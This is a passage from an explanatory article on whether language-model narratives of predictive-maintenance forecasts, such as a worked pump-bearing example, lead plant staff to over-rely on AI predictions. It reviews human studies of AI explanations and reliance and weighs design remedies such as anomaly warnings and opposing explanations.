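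The narratives made the judges more likely to call any forecast reliable, which can look like progress. Suppose a plant receives 1,000 forecasts, 20 of them based on faulty inputs, and its staff respond exactly as these judges did.

| | Without narrative | With narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty inputs caught | 6 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| False warnings | 49 | 16 |
| Correct judgments overall | 93.7% | 96.7% |

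Overall accuracy would rise by three points, but the staff would miss 17 faulty inputs instead of 14. Evaluators who looked only at overall accuracy would recommend the narratives.

The experiment's definition of "reliable" is debatable because it included every forecast from a genuine input, even those with errors of up to 80%. This doesn't affect the result for falsified inputs.

### How a faithful narrative can hide a faulty sensor

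The same thing could happen with the pump. Suppose its temperature sensor has come loose and shows 60 °C when the bearing is at 84 °C. The prediction model estimates a 37% probability of failure instead of 62%, so there is no alarm.

| Feature | Value in the record | Plant average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 7.1 mm/s | 2.8 mm/s | +0.24 |
| Load | 92% of rated | 75% of rated | +0.12 |
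| Hours since lubrication | 2,900 | 1,400 | −0.05 |
| Bearing temperature | 60 °C | 66 °C | −0.04 |

A language model could write this narrative.

> This bearing has an estimated 37% probability of failing within seven days, which is below the alarm threshold. Strong vibration raises the estimate by 24 points, and a heavy load raises it by 12. The time since the last lubrication lowers it by 5 points, and a bearing temperature of 60 °C, below the plant average, lowers it by 4.

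Every sign, rank and value in the narrative matches the record, and the attributions add up to the estimate (0.10 + 0.24 + 0.12 − 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.37), so the narrative would pass every check of its faithfulness. But it makes the cool bearing seem reassuring, whereas an engineer who saw only the readings might have wondered how a pump with such strong vibration and a heavy load could be running cooler than average.

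If a loose sensor corrupts a pump's recorded readings, an explanation based on them will contain the same error. A faithfulness score won't detect it, because the score only compares the explanation with the recorded readings. Editing the explanation won't help either, because it already matches them. Someone has to check the readings against the pump itself, or at least against what is normal for a pump under the same load.

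A language model could make that comparison itself, because its training text contains plenty about bearings and winter heating. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 apparently didn't use this knowledge to warn about the falsified inputs. Both are old by now, and current models might do better, particularly if the prompt asks them to point out implausible readings. These warnings would have to be separate from the reasons for the prediction, or the model could start overriding the explainer's output again.

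### Would people be misled too?

The main weakness of these five experiments is that no people took part. Language-model judges have known biases, and it isn't obvious that a text GPT-4o rates as reassuring would reassure a maintenance engineer.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, had 14 language models repeat five human studies of explanations to see whether they would rank the types of explanation in the same order as people. In one study, on reliance, people classified incomes without AI advice, with advice and feature importance, or with advice and two similar cases, and did best with the similar cases. All 14 models' rankings correlated positively with the human ranking, but only eight did so reliably. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.5, which with three conditions means that it swapped two adjacent ones.

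Kenny and colleagues expect the order of the scores to be more reliable than the size of the difference between them, but show why even the order can be wrong. Suppose people score 62% with one explanation and 60% with another. If a language model scores 1 point too high with the first and 4 points too high with the second, it gets 63% and 64%, which reverses the order. The small differences in the first four experiments are therefore poor evidence about people. The halved detection rate in the fifth is a better reason for concern, but it does not estimate how many faulty inputs engineers would miss.

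Another experiment suggests that a simulated reader is a poor substitute for a real one. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied hints meant to help people recognize AI-written text. With hints from leading language models, 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions and were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing, although the models themselves are good at the task.

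The researchers then used these decisions to train a program that predicts how a person will decide after reading a hint. They rewarded a language model for writing hints that the program predicted would lead to correct decisions, and human accuracy rose to about 64% in a new experiment. When they trained the program on a language model's simulated decisions instead, human accuracy with the resulting hints was at least 8 percentage points lower.

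The human study closest to industrial narratives is Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. In a preregistered experiment, 320 people judged whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three-quarters also read its reasons, which the researchers had asked it to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

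The reasons did not improve accuracy in any style. People followed the prediction significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. When Marusich and colleagues separated correct from incorrect predictions, they found that reliance on the incorrect ones had in some cases risen at least as much as reliance on the correct ones. A neutral tone therefore does not prevent over-reliance, which means following advice when it is wrong. Reliance tapered off with the most persuasive texts, perhaps because readers found them exaggerated. The researchers had expected these texts to have the strongest effect.

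These reasons came from the model that made the prediction, not from an explainer, so the experiment doesn't directly test SHAP-based narratives. Participants also learned after every decision whether they had been right. Operators rarely get such quick feedback, so they may take longer to notice that a convincing text can be wrong.

### When does an explanation help people catch mistakes?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared two kinds of problem. One was a visual puzzle in which people had to work out the missing panel of a pattern. The other came from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and required verbal logic. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right 60% of the time. If $A$ is the share of correct AI answers that people accept, and $R$ the share of wrong ones that they replace with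 the right answer, their accuracy is

$$0.6A+0.4R.$$

| Problem and support | Correct answers accepted ($A$) | Wrong answers corrected ($R$) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle: explanation by a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzle: probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic: AI answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic: explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
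| Logic: explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic: probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

On the puzzles, people were right 24.6% of the time without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time with it. Nothing added to the AI's answer made a significant difference, so the answer itself accounted for the gain. But on the logic questions, the language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points, and people accepted more of the correct answers and corrected more of the wrong ones.

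This is good evidence against the view that explanations only ever persuade. The difference is probably because readers of a logic question have all the facts on the page and can look for a gap in the argument. Readers given hints about AI-written text can similarly check whether the text has the feature described. The Siemens heatmaps could also be checked this way, but an explanation of a pump's failure probability can't.

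Each group had only 20 people, and even those given the best explanations corrected no more than half of the AI's mistakes.

### Can a different design prevent false reassurance?

Lukassen and colleagues proposed several remedies but did not test them. One is to show a warning about unusual inputs before the narrative, so that the prose doesn't obscure them. For the pump, the warning could read, "The temperature is unusually low for this load. Check the sensor before relying on the estimate."

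The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual. A temperature of 60 °C is normal for a lightly loaded pump, so a program that checked each reading against its usual range would find nothing wrong. If bearings at 92% load normally run at about 80 °C, with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a reading of 60 °C is four standard deviations too low, and a check that accounts for load would catch it. The falsified household data present the same problem, because low consumption is normal in summer but not in winter.

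A plant also has to limit false warnings. If a program runs ten independent checks on every record, and each has a 1% false-alarm rate, then $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%, of normal records will trigger at least one warning. Operators would soon learn to ignore the warnings. With a 0.1% rate per check, about 1% of normal records would trigger one.

Another proposal is to ask people for their own judgment before they see the prediction. A 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues supports this idea, since designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance. Shu and colleagues point out that the most helpful design also received the worst ratings, so a plant that chose the version its operators liked best could easily choose a less helpful one.

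Cohen and colleagues used this order in a separate experiment with 27 people and visual puzzles. Accuracy was 37.0% before people saw the AI's answer, 49.8% after they saw it, and 48.8% after they read or saw an explanation. Confidence rose only at the last step, from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. The explanation therefore raised confidence without raising accuracy, even though people had committed to an answer first. Everyone answered first, so the experiment doesn't show whether answering first reduced over-reliance.

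Asking for a first judgment may also have made people too reluctant to accept the AI's answers. For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that people would adopt a conflicting AI answer were 42% lower. The researchers had told participants that the AI was right about 76% of the time, but the participants' accuracy stayed far below that, so they probably kept many wrong answers. In a plant, it would make sense to ask for a first judgment only when a mistake would be expensive.

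Opposing explanations give the reader the best case against the prediction. They are easy to produce from an evidence record, because the attributions with the opposite sign are already there, and the language model doesn't have to invent objections. Whether they help depends on how often the prediction model is right. If it is right 90% of the time, and the opposing case raises the share of mistakes that people correct by 20 points but lowers the share of correct predictions they accept by 3 points, accuracy changes by

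$$0.1\times20-0.9\times3=-0.7$$

percentage points. The design could still pay if missed failures cost much more than unnecessary stops. An evaluation has to measure both effects, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists 13 studies that measured over-reliance and only 8 that measured the opposite error, under-reliance. With the loose sensor, an opposing explanation would stress the vibration and the load, which might prompt an inspection, but it would still treat the temperature as real.

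Researchers have tested stated uncertainty more often, with mixed results. On the visual puzzles, people who saw a probability for each answer corrected 37.5% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16.2% for those who read an explanation, although the differences between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. On the logic questions, showing probabilities was no better than showing the answer alone, possibly because those probabilities came from a general language model, while the puzzle probabilities came from a specialized neural network. Marusich and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which information about uncertainty improved decisions, and a comparison in which permanent disclaimers made people's reliance more appropriate, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed people down.

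A plant can also use probabilities to decide which predictions to accept automatically and which to leave to a person. In a calculation after the puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues accepted the AI's answer if its probability was far enough above that of the runner-up, and otherwise used the person's answer. This would have raised accuracy from 60.5% to 69.5%, but nobody has tried it with new participants. It would fail with the loose sensor if the prediction model was confident about the wrong reading. Stated uncertainty helps only when the model's probabilities reflect how likely it is to be wrong, and they may not for inputs unlike its training data.

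A plant can test any of these designs on its own staff by replaying old records, some with known sensor faults, and counting how many faults people catch with and without the narrative. It would need about 120 independent judgments of faulty records for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 15%, and more if each operator judges many records.
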